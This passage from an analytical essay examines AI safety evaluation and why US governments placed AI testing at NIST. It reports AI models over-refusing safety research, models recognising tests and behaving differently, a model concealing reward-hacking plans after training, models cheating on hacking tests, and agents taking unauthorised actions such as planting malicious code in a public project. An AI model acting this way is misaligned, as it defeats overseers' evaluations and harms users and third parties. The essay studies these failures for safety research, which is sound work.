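CAISI's ability ratings, for example, put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap is meaningful, but it doesn't make GPT-5.5 "58% more able", because CAISI could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction, and the percentage would then be 26%.

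Developers often report the most serious risks on an ordinal scale at best. In its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell how much the assessed risk rose or whether another company's "low" means the same.

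Even a ranking can fail. Suppose testers compare three models on hacking, chemistry and persuasion:

- On hacking, A is the most dangerous, then B, then C.
- On chemistry, B is the most dangerous, then C, then A.
- On persuasion, C is the most dangerous, then A, then B.

If AI system A scores as more dangerous than B on two of three tests, B scores as more dangerous than C on two, and C scores as more dangerous than A on two, the ranking is circular, and no single number can represent "more dangerous on most tests". Perrier accepts that AI may need partial rankings, or several scores instead of one. His paper is an outline, so it explains the conditions a measure of safety would have to meet but doesn't supply one.

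One reply is that safety doesn't need its own unit if testers can express it in familiar ones, such as how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, which look like similar results. But self-harm came up in about 5 of every 10,000 real queries and hateful content in 14. The estimated exposure is therefore

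(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001

for self-harm and

(1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00007

for hateful content, more than six times as much.

The same calculation also appears to contain an error. For violent and sexual content, the published inputs give about 0.0015 and 0.0090 respectively, but the paper lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. Swapping the two categories' frequencies produces the listed values and changes which category looks worse. A metrologist would probably see this as a reason to have a second laboratory check the work.

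Rates work well for harms that happen often enough to count. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that insurers' methods suit risks with an obvious financial cost, but can miss those that come from several risks interacting or from factors that are hard to quantify. Nobody knows how often an AI system would escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate that risk by multiplying frequency by severity. Measurement in familiar units therefore works better for toxic replies and bad medical advice than for the extreme dangers that led governments to found AI safety institutes.

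### Do existing benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Testers could manage without a unit if their tests measured the right concept, but two large reviews suggest that many tests don't, or that nobody has checked whether they do.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that presented language-model benchmarks. The papers came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and were published no later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the concept being measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

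About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only around four in ten benchmarks measured something with a stated and widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often had targets whose definitions were contested, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

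Choosing convenient questions can distort a result without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths contest that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that contest wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers.

Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate, so the review's percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest. But the overall pattern is too strong for their disagreement to explain.

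Yu and colleagues looked only at safety, reviewing 210 benchmarks. They recorded which risks each benchmark covered, how it turned them into numbers, and how it connected those numbers to the world:

- 38% (79 benchmarks) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, outside regulations or the standards of society.
- 68% (143) used isolated, single-turn interactions, in which the model gets one message and gives one reply.
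- 79% (166) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates.
- 81% (170) tested only for known risks with predefined triggers.
- 17% (36) distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

The single-turn figure may be the most worrying for security. Someone who wants help with a weapon can split the request into harmless-looking steps, and a one-message test would never detect that. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, since few researchers have checked how the score relates to harm. They conclude that good results can create a false sense of security. They call their counts indicative because people assigned the categories by hand.

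Both reviews are mostly evidence about published benchmarks, but government testers also use other methods, such as UK AISI's expert probing. Still, CAISI relied on several public benchmarks to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, so the weaknesses do affect government work.

Tests of AI agents can go wrong at more points, because software may write the tasks, play the user and grade the result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that the losses at each step compound. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should capture, the simulated user 80% and the grader 75%, the whole test preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb, and it's doubtful that anyone can express validity as a percentage this way.

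The specific failures that Caban collects from other studies are better evidence. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. In another study, swapping one simulated user for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on testing agents, and 26 of them reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

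These are failures of practice, and people who want more measurement can fairly reply that they show a need for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from educational testing for deciding how much a score can support. An official who hopes to conclude from a low hacking score that a model is safe to release would go through it roughly like this:

1. Define the conclusion. "The model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's network" is specific enough to check, while "the model is safe" isn't.
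2. List what has to be true for the score to support it. The tasks must resemble real break-ins, for example, and the testers must have got the model's best work.
3. Look for evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

In one case study, Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a sociology competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did badly, and some researchers wondered whether this showed that lives are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that it would show this only if researchers could rule out other causes, such as too little data or missing information about the families. Similarly, a low score on a test for dangerous abilities shows that an AI system lacks them only if evaluators can rule out other causes.

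Researchers have begun to run some of these checks. *Measuring what Matters* includes a checklist for benchmark designers, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree with scores on tests of the same concept and differ from scores on tests of other concepts. Validity therefore looks like a problem that money and time could reduce, at least as long as the model being tested doesn't react to the test.

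### Models that recognise a test

A steel weight has the same mass whether or not it is being weighed, but an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better or worse than it would with real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can recognize a test. Two of its authors work at UK AISI. The researchers collected 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about each record, such as whether the output was likely to go to a user or an evaluator. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

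These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. The real records also came from public collections that probably don't match any company's traffic. A model can also pick up on irrelevant clues. About 11% of the variation in ratings of real records came from which model had written the replies.

UK AISI found a more awkward pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic published the results in the model's 2026 system card:

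| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than its predecessors but was better at recognising them. Testers who looked only at the model's remarks would have concluded that the problem was going away. The frequency of these remarks also hasn't followed a steady trend, as Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

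UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 over three working days and found no case in which it sabotaged safety research. It warned that the model's awareness of being tested made this finding less certain, since the model might act differently given a real opportunity. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also found no egregious misbehaviour, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model talked about being tested so often. A metrologist would probably approve of that decision, because a laboratory shouldn't certify results from an instrument it doesn't trust.

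Developers can check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested, even when its output doesn't express this. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural tests. The model's output expressed suspicion in about 1.1% of individual turns, while its internal activity clearly suggested suspicion in 6.8% and was ambiguous in another 9.4%. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough to believe that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably comprehensively.

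It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers have found effects that differ between models in both size and direction.

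The benchmark *SayDo* (2026), which covers models that control simulated robots, gives an idea of the possible error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the rest. If the model were suspicious in a fifth of test episodes and never in real use, the test would report

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

when the true rate was 39%. If it were suspicious in every test episode, the test would report 24%. Running more episodes wouldn't correct either figure. This calculation assumes that suspicion caused the better behaviour, which is uncertain, because the episodes that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. One model's reasoning described its situation as a simulated test and suggested that refusing might be the right answer, but the model then carried out the risky instruction.

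People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, and researchers have found ways to work around this. AI testers have begun to do the same. Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable a test is along with the safety results. UK AISI plans more work on measuring and reducing models' awareness that they are being tested. Other researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it acted as it did with real users. That method requires access to the model's inner workings, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

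Testers cannot yet state the effect of awareness as a margin of error, so tests are more convincing when they find danger than when they don't. If a model breaks into a well-built copy of a company's network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about its situation. If it fails, or behaves perfectly, testers still have to rule out that it was holding back. Even a success needs checking, because the model may have found a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of UK AISI hacking tests tried to get around the rules.

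### Measuring a danger and reducing it

Even if testers solved all these problems and could state exactly how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, the novice would still get the help. Critics of governments' focus on evaluation can point out that testing doesn't fix anything and that it occupies specialists who could be working on fixes. The *Singapore Consensus* gives this view some support by treating risk assessment as one of three areas of research, alongside building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also notes that when a company discovers worrying behaviour, the remaining risk depends partly on whether staff can alert senior leaders and get the problem fixed.

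The usual reply is that nobody can tell whether a fix works, or which of two fixes works better, without measuring. Perrier calls measurement "the flip side of control". Claude Opus 4.6 is a small example. UK AISI had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with research on AI safety. Anthropic reproduced the problem with its own set of requests and tried to fix it in Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that refusals fell from around 60% to 14% on its own set. They fell from about 60% to 26% on UK AISI's tasks.

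Both tests showed an improvement, but the outside test showed a smaller one, which is a good reason to have an outside tester. One request that Opus 4.6 still refused came from a researcher who wanted help disguising tests so that models couldn't recognise them. Its stated reason was that this would undermine safety evaluations.

This example was fairly easy because a refusal is visible and the model had no apparent reason to hide it. Using a measurement to fix a model can also make that measurement unreliable. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to conceal them. The measured rate of cheating plans would have fallen while the cheating continued.

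Some protections need little measurement. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. In the worst run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project that volunteers maintain. Cutting off the agents' internet access would have prevented this regardless of how well they could hack. The incident also shows that testing can itself cause harm.

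Besides recognizing tests, a model can mistake a real situation for a test. It may then do things it would avoid if it recognized that the consequences were real. When Anthropic reviewed a series of cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

So the reply is right about safeguards whose effects are uncertain, such as a new training method, but it is much weaker for simple barriers. The reply also justifies measuring only as much as a decision requires, because a more precise score is of little use to a government that never decides what to do about a bad one.

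### Who defines the benchmark

A decision based on a test also gives power to whoever designed the test. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that benchmarks concentrate power in the organisations that define them and those that score highest on them. A laboratory with a high score gains prestige, citations and trust. Other researchers then build systems to do well on the same benchmark, so its designers influence what the field works on. As competitive systems become more expensive, more of the rewards go to a few rich companies.

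They describe the result as structural injustice, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's concept of harm that comes from many people following normal and individually defensible practices, without anyone necessarily intending it. Small laboratories lose influence, and people who write and label test questions often receive low and unstable pay. Users can also lose out. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier found that several of the 20 sets of benchmark questions they examined asked disproportionately about men and Western places, so a model can score well on them and still serve other people badly.

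The most specific evidence concerns conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, and later used it to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. While the partnership was secret, outsiders couldn't have known to ask whether OpenAI had cheated, though this evidence doesn't show that it did.

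Researchers have widely used a benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts to judge whether models produce hateful language. It takes its scores from an online service, the Perspective API, that is due to close. This would trouble a metrologist, because the benchmark's users have in effect relied on a reference standard that someone else could withdraw.

The evidence for some of the paper's broader claims is thinner. Whether the effects amount to oppression is a philosophical judgement, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the big companies' power comes from benchmarks rather than money and computing. Without benchmarks, companies would still make claims about their models, and outsiders would find those claims harder to challenge. NIST's 2019 face recognition study is a good counterexample, because people whom the software misidentified more often could use the study's measurements as evidence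 against the vendors.

Still, the critique is right that someone has to decide which harms count and how to weigh them, however precise the measurements are. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state whose values they used, and treat disagreement between groups about what is harmful as information rather than noise to average away. NIST helps here by publishing drafts and inviting comments, which lets people object to a definition before others start to depend on it, but people can't do this with the American government's hacking benchmark because it is classified.

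## Does inheritance or deliberate choice explain the weight on evaluation?

Measurement scientists can improve AI tests a good deal, but they can't yet show that an AI system is safe. Governments put testing first anyway, either because officials had other reasons for choosing it or because earlier decisions had made it the easy option.

Social scientists call the second possibility path dependence. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Paul Pierson, 2000) uses the term to mean that each step along a path makes the path harder to leave. This claim is worth testing at NIST because it could be false, whereas the looser meaning people often give the term, that history matters, is true of nearly everything.

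### How an early lead can last

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Christopher Sholes spent about six years after 1867 rearranging his machine's keys so that its typebars would jam less often, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors then began to sell typewriters without typebars, which couldn't jam like this, and some had a more sensible keyboard. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

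David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices got more value from a typewriter if typists already knew its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Retraining typists was also expensive, while rearranging the keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

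He compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Start with one red ball and one black one, draw one at random, and put it back along with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have a probability of

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

which is twice what three coin tosses would give. The hundredth draw, by contrast, changes the mix by less than one percentage point. In this simple version the urn can settle at any proportion of red to black. With stronger feedback, one colour takes over almost completely.

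In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Brian Arthur modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He found that chance events could lock an economy into a technology that might not be the most efficient, and that standard taxes and subsidies would not easily change the outcome.

Something similar could happen with government agencies. Suppose a congressional committee rates the Department of Energy at 10 for an AI task and NIST at 8, then adds a point for every AI task an agency has already done. If both have the same experience, the committee picks Energy. Once NIST has done three more tasks than Energy, it leads by a point and gets the job. By October 2023, NIST had a presidential assignment on standards, a statute and a finished risk framework. The scores are only illustrative, since Energy's laboratories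 also had plenty of AI experience, but a modest early lead could have mattered in this way.

Pierson thinks politics is even more prone to this than the economy. He takes four conditions from Arthur: high start-up costs, learning by doing, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that tend to be self-fulfilling. A better competitor may eventually drive a bad firm out of a market, but NIST has no rival measurement agency that could take its customers. Political results are also harder to judge than profits, and legislators often write laws to be hard for their opponents to undo. Politicians who changed course would suffer the political damage now, while the benefits might arrive under a successor. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010".

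Pierson's example of a government reversing an established path is Britain's move to the metric system, which would have been difficult or impossible through the market. Switching was fairly easy for each user, and the main problem was getting everyone to switch at once, which a government can order. Path dependence should therefore be weak wherever officials can order a change and few people have to relearn much.

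### A lasting choice may be a good one

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that a choice can last without having been a mistake. They distinguish three cases, which would look like this at NIST:

- NIST was as good a home for the institute as any other, and moving it now would cost more than it's worth.
- NIST turned out to be a worse home than some alternative, but nobody could have known that in 2023.
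- Officials knew of a better home that they could have used, or could have found out about one, and chose NIST anyway.

Only the last is an avoidable error. Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare in markets, because investors who spot a better option can profit from it. They also dispute the typewriter story. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. If that were right, it's hard to see why large employers didn't retrain their typists. David answers that an employer who paid for the training could lose the typist to another firm.

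Pierson replies that investors can't buy shares in a better way of organising government, so market remedies help little in politics. He adds that whether a mistake was avoidable matters much more when giving advice than when explaining what happened. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) accept that researchers know less about path dependence outside markets.

NIST could have been the best home available and still have been chosen because of its history. These two explanations are hard to separate, because the decades of testing that made it harder to go elsewhere also made NIST better at testing. The objection does show, though, that the AI centre's continued presence at NIST isn't evidence that anyone is stuck with the arrangement.

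### Old institutions, new purposes

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (1999) accepts that feedback matters in politics but calls the keyboard model both "too contingent and too deterministic". It is too contingent because political choices rarely start from a blank slate. NIST had been running AI evaluations for fifty years when it received its first presidential AI assignment in 2019, so its selection was hardly random. The model is too deterministic because it treats the first choice as nearly final. A firm that chooses the wrong keyboard may go bankrupt, but people who lose a political fight usually stay and wait for better conditions, or use the institution for something its founders didn't intend.

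Thelen gives the example of job classifications in American factories, which employers introduced to control workers. Unions couldn't get rid of the classifications, so they attached their own rules to them. Over time the system became a means of union control that employers attacked and unions defended.

Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* sorts such changes into four types. The likely type depends on whether opponents can block a change and how much freedom people have to interpret the existing rules. American AI policy has examples of all four.

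| Type of change | What people do | Can opponents block change? | Room for interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Add new rules beside the old ones | Yes | Little | Congress let NIST set up AI testbeds in 2022, on top of its earlier duties |
| Drift | Leave the rules alone while circumstances change | Yes | Much | NIST's duties under the 2020 Act came to cover chatbots, which were barely in use when it passed |
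| Displacement | Replace old rules with new ones | No | Little | President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order and later issued his own |
| Conversion | Use existing rules for a new purpose | No | Much | The Department of Commerce turned a safety institute into a centre for standards and innovation |

Conversion was the likely outcome for the AI centre, because no statute protected it and its basic task of developing tests and guidance could suit almost any goal. A new administration could change its name and purpose without replacing its methods. The 2020 Act is safer, because only Congress can repeal it. Giovanni Capoccia, who studies the same kind of gradual change, finds that incumbents can sometimes delay or prevent it if they have power over the timing of reform, but the centre's staff had no such power.

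### What could hold NIST to its path?

Thelen complains that scholars often mention sunk costs and vested interests without applying the ideas. She wants to know who has invested in an arrangement and how they sustain that investment. Four mechanisms could sustain it at NIST, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

Sunk expertise is the most obvious form of inheritance. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's internal codes and channels of information to long-lasting equipment. NIST's equivalent includes its hidden test sets, its scoring software and the staff who know how to run a competition between rival teams. But those staff mostly work in its older divisions, outside the AI centre. Sunk expertise can explain the new AI Technology Evaluation, which closely resembles the speech tests. It explains the centre's work on hacking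 and agent hijacking less well, because NIST's speech and face testers had never done that kind of work.

Recruitment would keep NIST focused on measurement if people trained in it kept hiring others like themselves. This didn't happen at the centre, where nearly everyone in early 2025 was a recent hire and the head of AI safety had come from alignment research. Reported threats to resign over that appointment suggest that some longer-serving staff cared who joined, but the appointment went ahead.

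The legal mandate is a firmer constraint. Congress told NIST to develop frameworks, standards, guidelines and methods but gave it no power to make anyone use them, so even an ambitious director couldn't turn the mandate into a licensing scheme. The mandate does allow research on making models safer, which the institute planned in 2024.

The best candidate mechanism is probably professional standards of good work. Metrologists respect a colleague who defines the quantity first, documents the procedure and states the uncertainty. These standards also affect people who join from AI companies without that training, because readers of NIST publications expect these things and complain when they're missing. The House members who wrote to NIST in December 2023 complained about construct validity before the institute had published any evaluations. The centre's later advice on what an accuracy score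 refers to and how to calculate its error is what this mechanism would produce. But machine learning researchers outside NIST have also been asking for better statistics, so some of this would have happened anyway.

### Four other explanations

Politicians may have favoured testing because it isn't regulation. The 2019 order and the 2023 House hearing suggest that measurement suited people who opposed new rules or couldn't agree on them. A government that wants to be seen acting without committing itself to rules would look for a body like NIST.

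In the law journal article *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, information scientists Abdu and Jacobs (2026) contrast AI with most other industries, where experts and affected groups agree on a standard before anyone evaluates whether a product meets it. In AI, they argue, the evaluation often comes first and takes the place of the agreed standard. A company that publishes its own safety tests can then borrow the authority of a process it hasn't gone through. In Senate subcommittee testimony that they quote, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI with aircraft and cars, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read the comparison as a case for delaying regulation.

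This criticism applies more to tests that companies write for themselves than to NIST's guidance, which goes through drafts and public comment. But NIST's guidance covers how to run a test and leaves open what result is acceptable. If politicians never settle that, even good guidance can help them put off a decision.

A more sympathetic explanation is that governments needed information. Apart from a few small projects, the British and American governments don't build frontier models, so they can't redesign them, but they can ask to examine them. On this account, evaluation also comes first because the other options depend on it. For example, a legislator who wants to limit how much help a model gives with chemical weapons needs some way to measure that help.

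*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) shows that evaluation is a normal part of American government. It describes a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. A federal agency planning a high-stakes use could not properly have accepted those terms, because budget-office rules require it to test and monitor such systems. General laws on agency performance, evidence and procurement, which are not specific to AI, also create duties to evaluate. This suggests an inheritance much broader than NIST's. Officials who had never heard of the speech tests would still have regarded evaluation as part of responsible administration.

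Another possibility is that governments emphasised evaluation because the method was ready to use, while nobody had an equally developed plan for alternatives such as an AI licensing agency. Nonprofit evaluators tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself before OpenAI released it in March 2023. That September, Anthropic published a policy that tied extra safeguards to the results of such tests. A minister preparing for a summit in November could adopt this approach and hire people who already practised it.

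The last explanation, from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), is that officials turn to strict quantitative rules mostly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed formal cost-benefit analysis while railways, electric utilities and rival agencies were contesting its projects. French state engineers had a more secure position and kept more room for their own judgement. Victorian actuaries in Britain likewise resisted rules that would have replaced their judgement. Numbers let a weak agency present a decision as the outcome of a procedure instead of somebody's preference. Allen Astin's defence of the battery-additive tests in 1953 fits this well, though the numbers saved his job without stopping sales of the additive.

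### Checking the predictions

Inheritance and deliberate choice imply different things about when testing began, what happens in countries without a metrology host, how NIST changed after 2025, and what happens when security agencies take part.

| Explanation | Timing | Countries without a metrology host | NIST after 2025 | Security agencies take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Gradual growth from older work | Less testing, or a different kind | Methods outlast new leaders and goals | They rely on NIST, or test differently |
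| Avoiding regulation | Testing grows when pressure for rules does | Testing where governments avoid binding rules | Testing stays, and anything like a rule goes | Participation stays voluntary |
| Need for information | Testing grows when private models outrun officials' knowledge | Testing everywhere, with rules to follow | Testing continues under any government | They test too, because they need answers |
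| A ready method | Testing for danger starts soon after 2022 | Similar tests and similar staff | Tests follow the dangers that companies also test for | They adopt existing tests |
| Protection by numbers | Procedures multiply when critics attack | Weak institutes rely on scores, secure ones on judgement | More statistics and formal methods | Powerful agencies use more judgement and publish less |
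| **What happened** | Accuracy tests from the 1960s, danger tests from 2023 | Testing in all the best-documented cases | New name and goals, more detailed methods, less on reducing risk | A classified benchmark in a voluntary scheme, with NIST as an adviser |

The timing counts against inheritance as the reason for testing dangerous abilities. NIST had been able to run hidden tests for decades, and its methods didn't change in 2023. But within about a year, chatbots had become popular, people were calling for regulation, and evaluators had a method to offer. These changes came too close together for the date to help choose between the other explanations. The 2019 and 2020 assignments are more informative, because they came before evaluators had that method and before most officials had any reason to worry about chatbots. Inheritance and the wish to avoid regulation can both explain them.

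Evidence from other countries also counts against the simplest inheritance explanation. Britain put its institute in a ministry rather than a standards agency, and gave it far more money for testing than the American one was likely to get. The European Union requires evaluations alongside binding rules, so a wish to avoid regulation can't be the general reason governments evaluate. Both cases fit the explanation that governments needed information. They also fit the explanation that a method was already available, since the institutes hired from the same small field and copied each other's procedures.

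That copying could itself produce path dependence, even if NIST had little to do with the original choice of benchmarks. If evaluators in Seoul and London use the same software and methods, they can compare results and share improvements, so they have less reason to develop something else. Pierson would call these coordination effects, and they could keep governments using benchmarks just as they kept typists using QWERTY.

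When metrologists take part in AI evaluation, they seem to ask similar questions in different countries. Britain's National Physical Laboratory joined late, with plans much like the American centre's. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, organises most of its research around particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This is decent evidence that inheritance affects the content of the work, though it comes from very few laboratories.

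The survival of NIST's measurement work in 2025 is only weak evidence for inheritance, because testing requirements also survived the change of government at the White House budget office, which has little or no measurement tradition. At NIST, the administration replaced the centre's name and stated purpose, while its staff went on defining quantities and calculating errors in even more detail. Ho and colleagues describe almost the same pattern at the budget office. In 2024, under Biden, the office set rules for federal agencies' use of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In 2025, under Trump, it replaced those categories with "high-impact" AI but kept the requirements to test systems before use, assess their effects, have someone else in the agency review that assessment, and continue monitoring.

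The wish to avoid regulation better explains why guidance on reducing risk disappeared. A document on how developers should manage misuse looks more like a rule than a paper on error bars does, even if both are voluntary. But the centre later published practices for incidents during training and testing, so the administration evidently didn't object to all advice on what developers should do.

Some evidence also supports Porter's account. The institute came close to losing most of its staff in early 2025, and the centre's next research agenda was about validity and uncertainty, which are safe subjects for an agency under suspicion. The better-funded British institute has made more use of expert probing, which depends heavily on the experts' judgement. But this compares only two institutes, which differ in many other ways. Relying on numbers also did little to protect the American centre in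 2026, when the administration reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its results on particular models. That shows the limits of the strategy, but it doesn't refute Porter, whose argument is about why weak agencies turn to numbers.

Security agencies have taken part in two different ways. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute launched a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to Ho and colleagues, it pooled several agencies' expertise for joint risk assessments and adversarial tests. The institute also worked with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories helped test models. At that point other agencies were joining a group that NIST had set up.

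About nineteen months later, Trump's order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the classified hacking benchmark, with NIST as one of several advisers. The White House would have found this harder if moving the work away from NIST had been very disruptive. The change resembles Britain's metric conversion in one respect, because a government can reassign a task by order when few people have to relearn anything. The security agencies already had hackers and secure computers, so they may have had less to learn for this task than NIST.

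The security agencies still chose a benchmark with a threshold, so a government can want a score even when no measurement laboratory is in charge. This supports the explanation that governments evaluate because they need information. The scheme is also voluntary and explicitly excludes licensing, which supports the explanation that they want to avoid regulation. The case only partly fits Porter's account. As he would expect, a powerful agency keeps its methods secret and its director makes the decision, but the director uses a numerical threshold, which a confident official might have done without. Nobody outside can check whether the benchmark follows NIST's advice on validity, so we can't tell from it how far the measurement tradition has spread.

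### Three outcomes with different causes

Inheritance and deliberate choice conflict less as explanations if we ask separately why governments evaluate AI, why the United States does so at NIST, and why NIST mostly produces test methods and guidance.

Governments took up AI evaluation because officials needed to know what private companies' models could do, and a small field had recently developed a way to find out. NIST's history explains little about that choice. The same reasons apply to Britain, France and the European Union as well as the United States. They may also apply to China, although its government told companies how to test their own systems and had other aims, including censorship. The wish to avoid regulation probably matters more to what happens after a test. It helps explain why American officials have put so much effort into measuring danger but have done little to decide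 what level of danger is unacceptable.

Inheritance explains much more about why the United States put the work at NIST, which already had the earlier assignments, the statute and established links with industry. The wish to avoid regulation can't explain the choice alone, because the Department of Energy also had strong laboratories and doesn't regulate AI either. A new research centre would have taken more than a year to set up, and a new regulator would have needed a law. This is a fairly mild form of path dependence, in which earlier decisions made one option quick and the others slow.

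The measurement tradition shows most clearly in the form of NIST's work, but money and politics also help explain the emphasis on evaluation. An agency that can't afford much computing or many specialists can still write guidance and ask for comments. The institute's 2024 plans included guidelines for reducing risk and research on safety, so NIST, its host, didn't confine it to measurement. The next administration preferred standards and measurement, which suited NIST's mandate and habits. If metrology had been the only cause, the agendas under the two administrations should have looked more alike.

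Inheritance and choice therefore overlap in the American case. When Raimondo praised NIST's long history of developing standards, she was giving its inherited habits as her reason for choosing it. Kratsios did much the same in 2025 when he told the agency to go back to basics, though his account of those basics was rather selective. A government that freely chooses a measurement agency to work on AI can still expect that agency to concentrate on measurement.

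Inheritance and deliberate choice were probably both necessary. Officials who wanted AI systems tested would have had much less reason to choose NIST if it had never tested one. But if they had wanted to license AI developers, NIST's experience with speech and face recognition wouldn't have made it the right agency. Each time officials chose NIST, they added to the record that later officials would consult. That record included the work of Elham Tabassi, who had worked on most of the earlier assignments before she joined the AI Safety Institute.

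The same reasoning can also lead officials away from NIST, which usually publishes its methods and invites outsiders to criticise them. That openness is a drawback if a test could teach someone to break into a bank. When the White House wanted a secret test in 2026, it turned to agencies with experience of working in secrecy.
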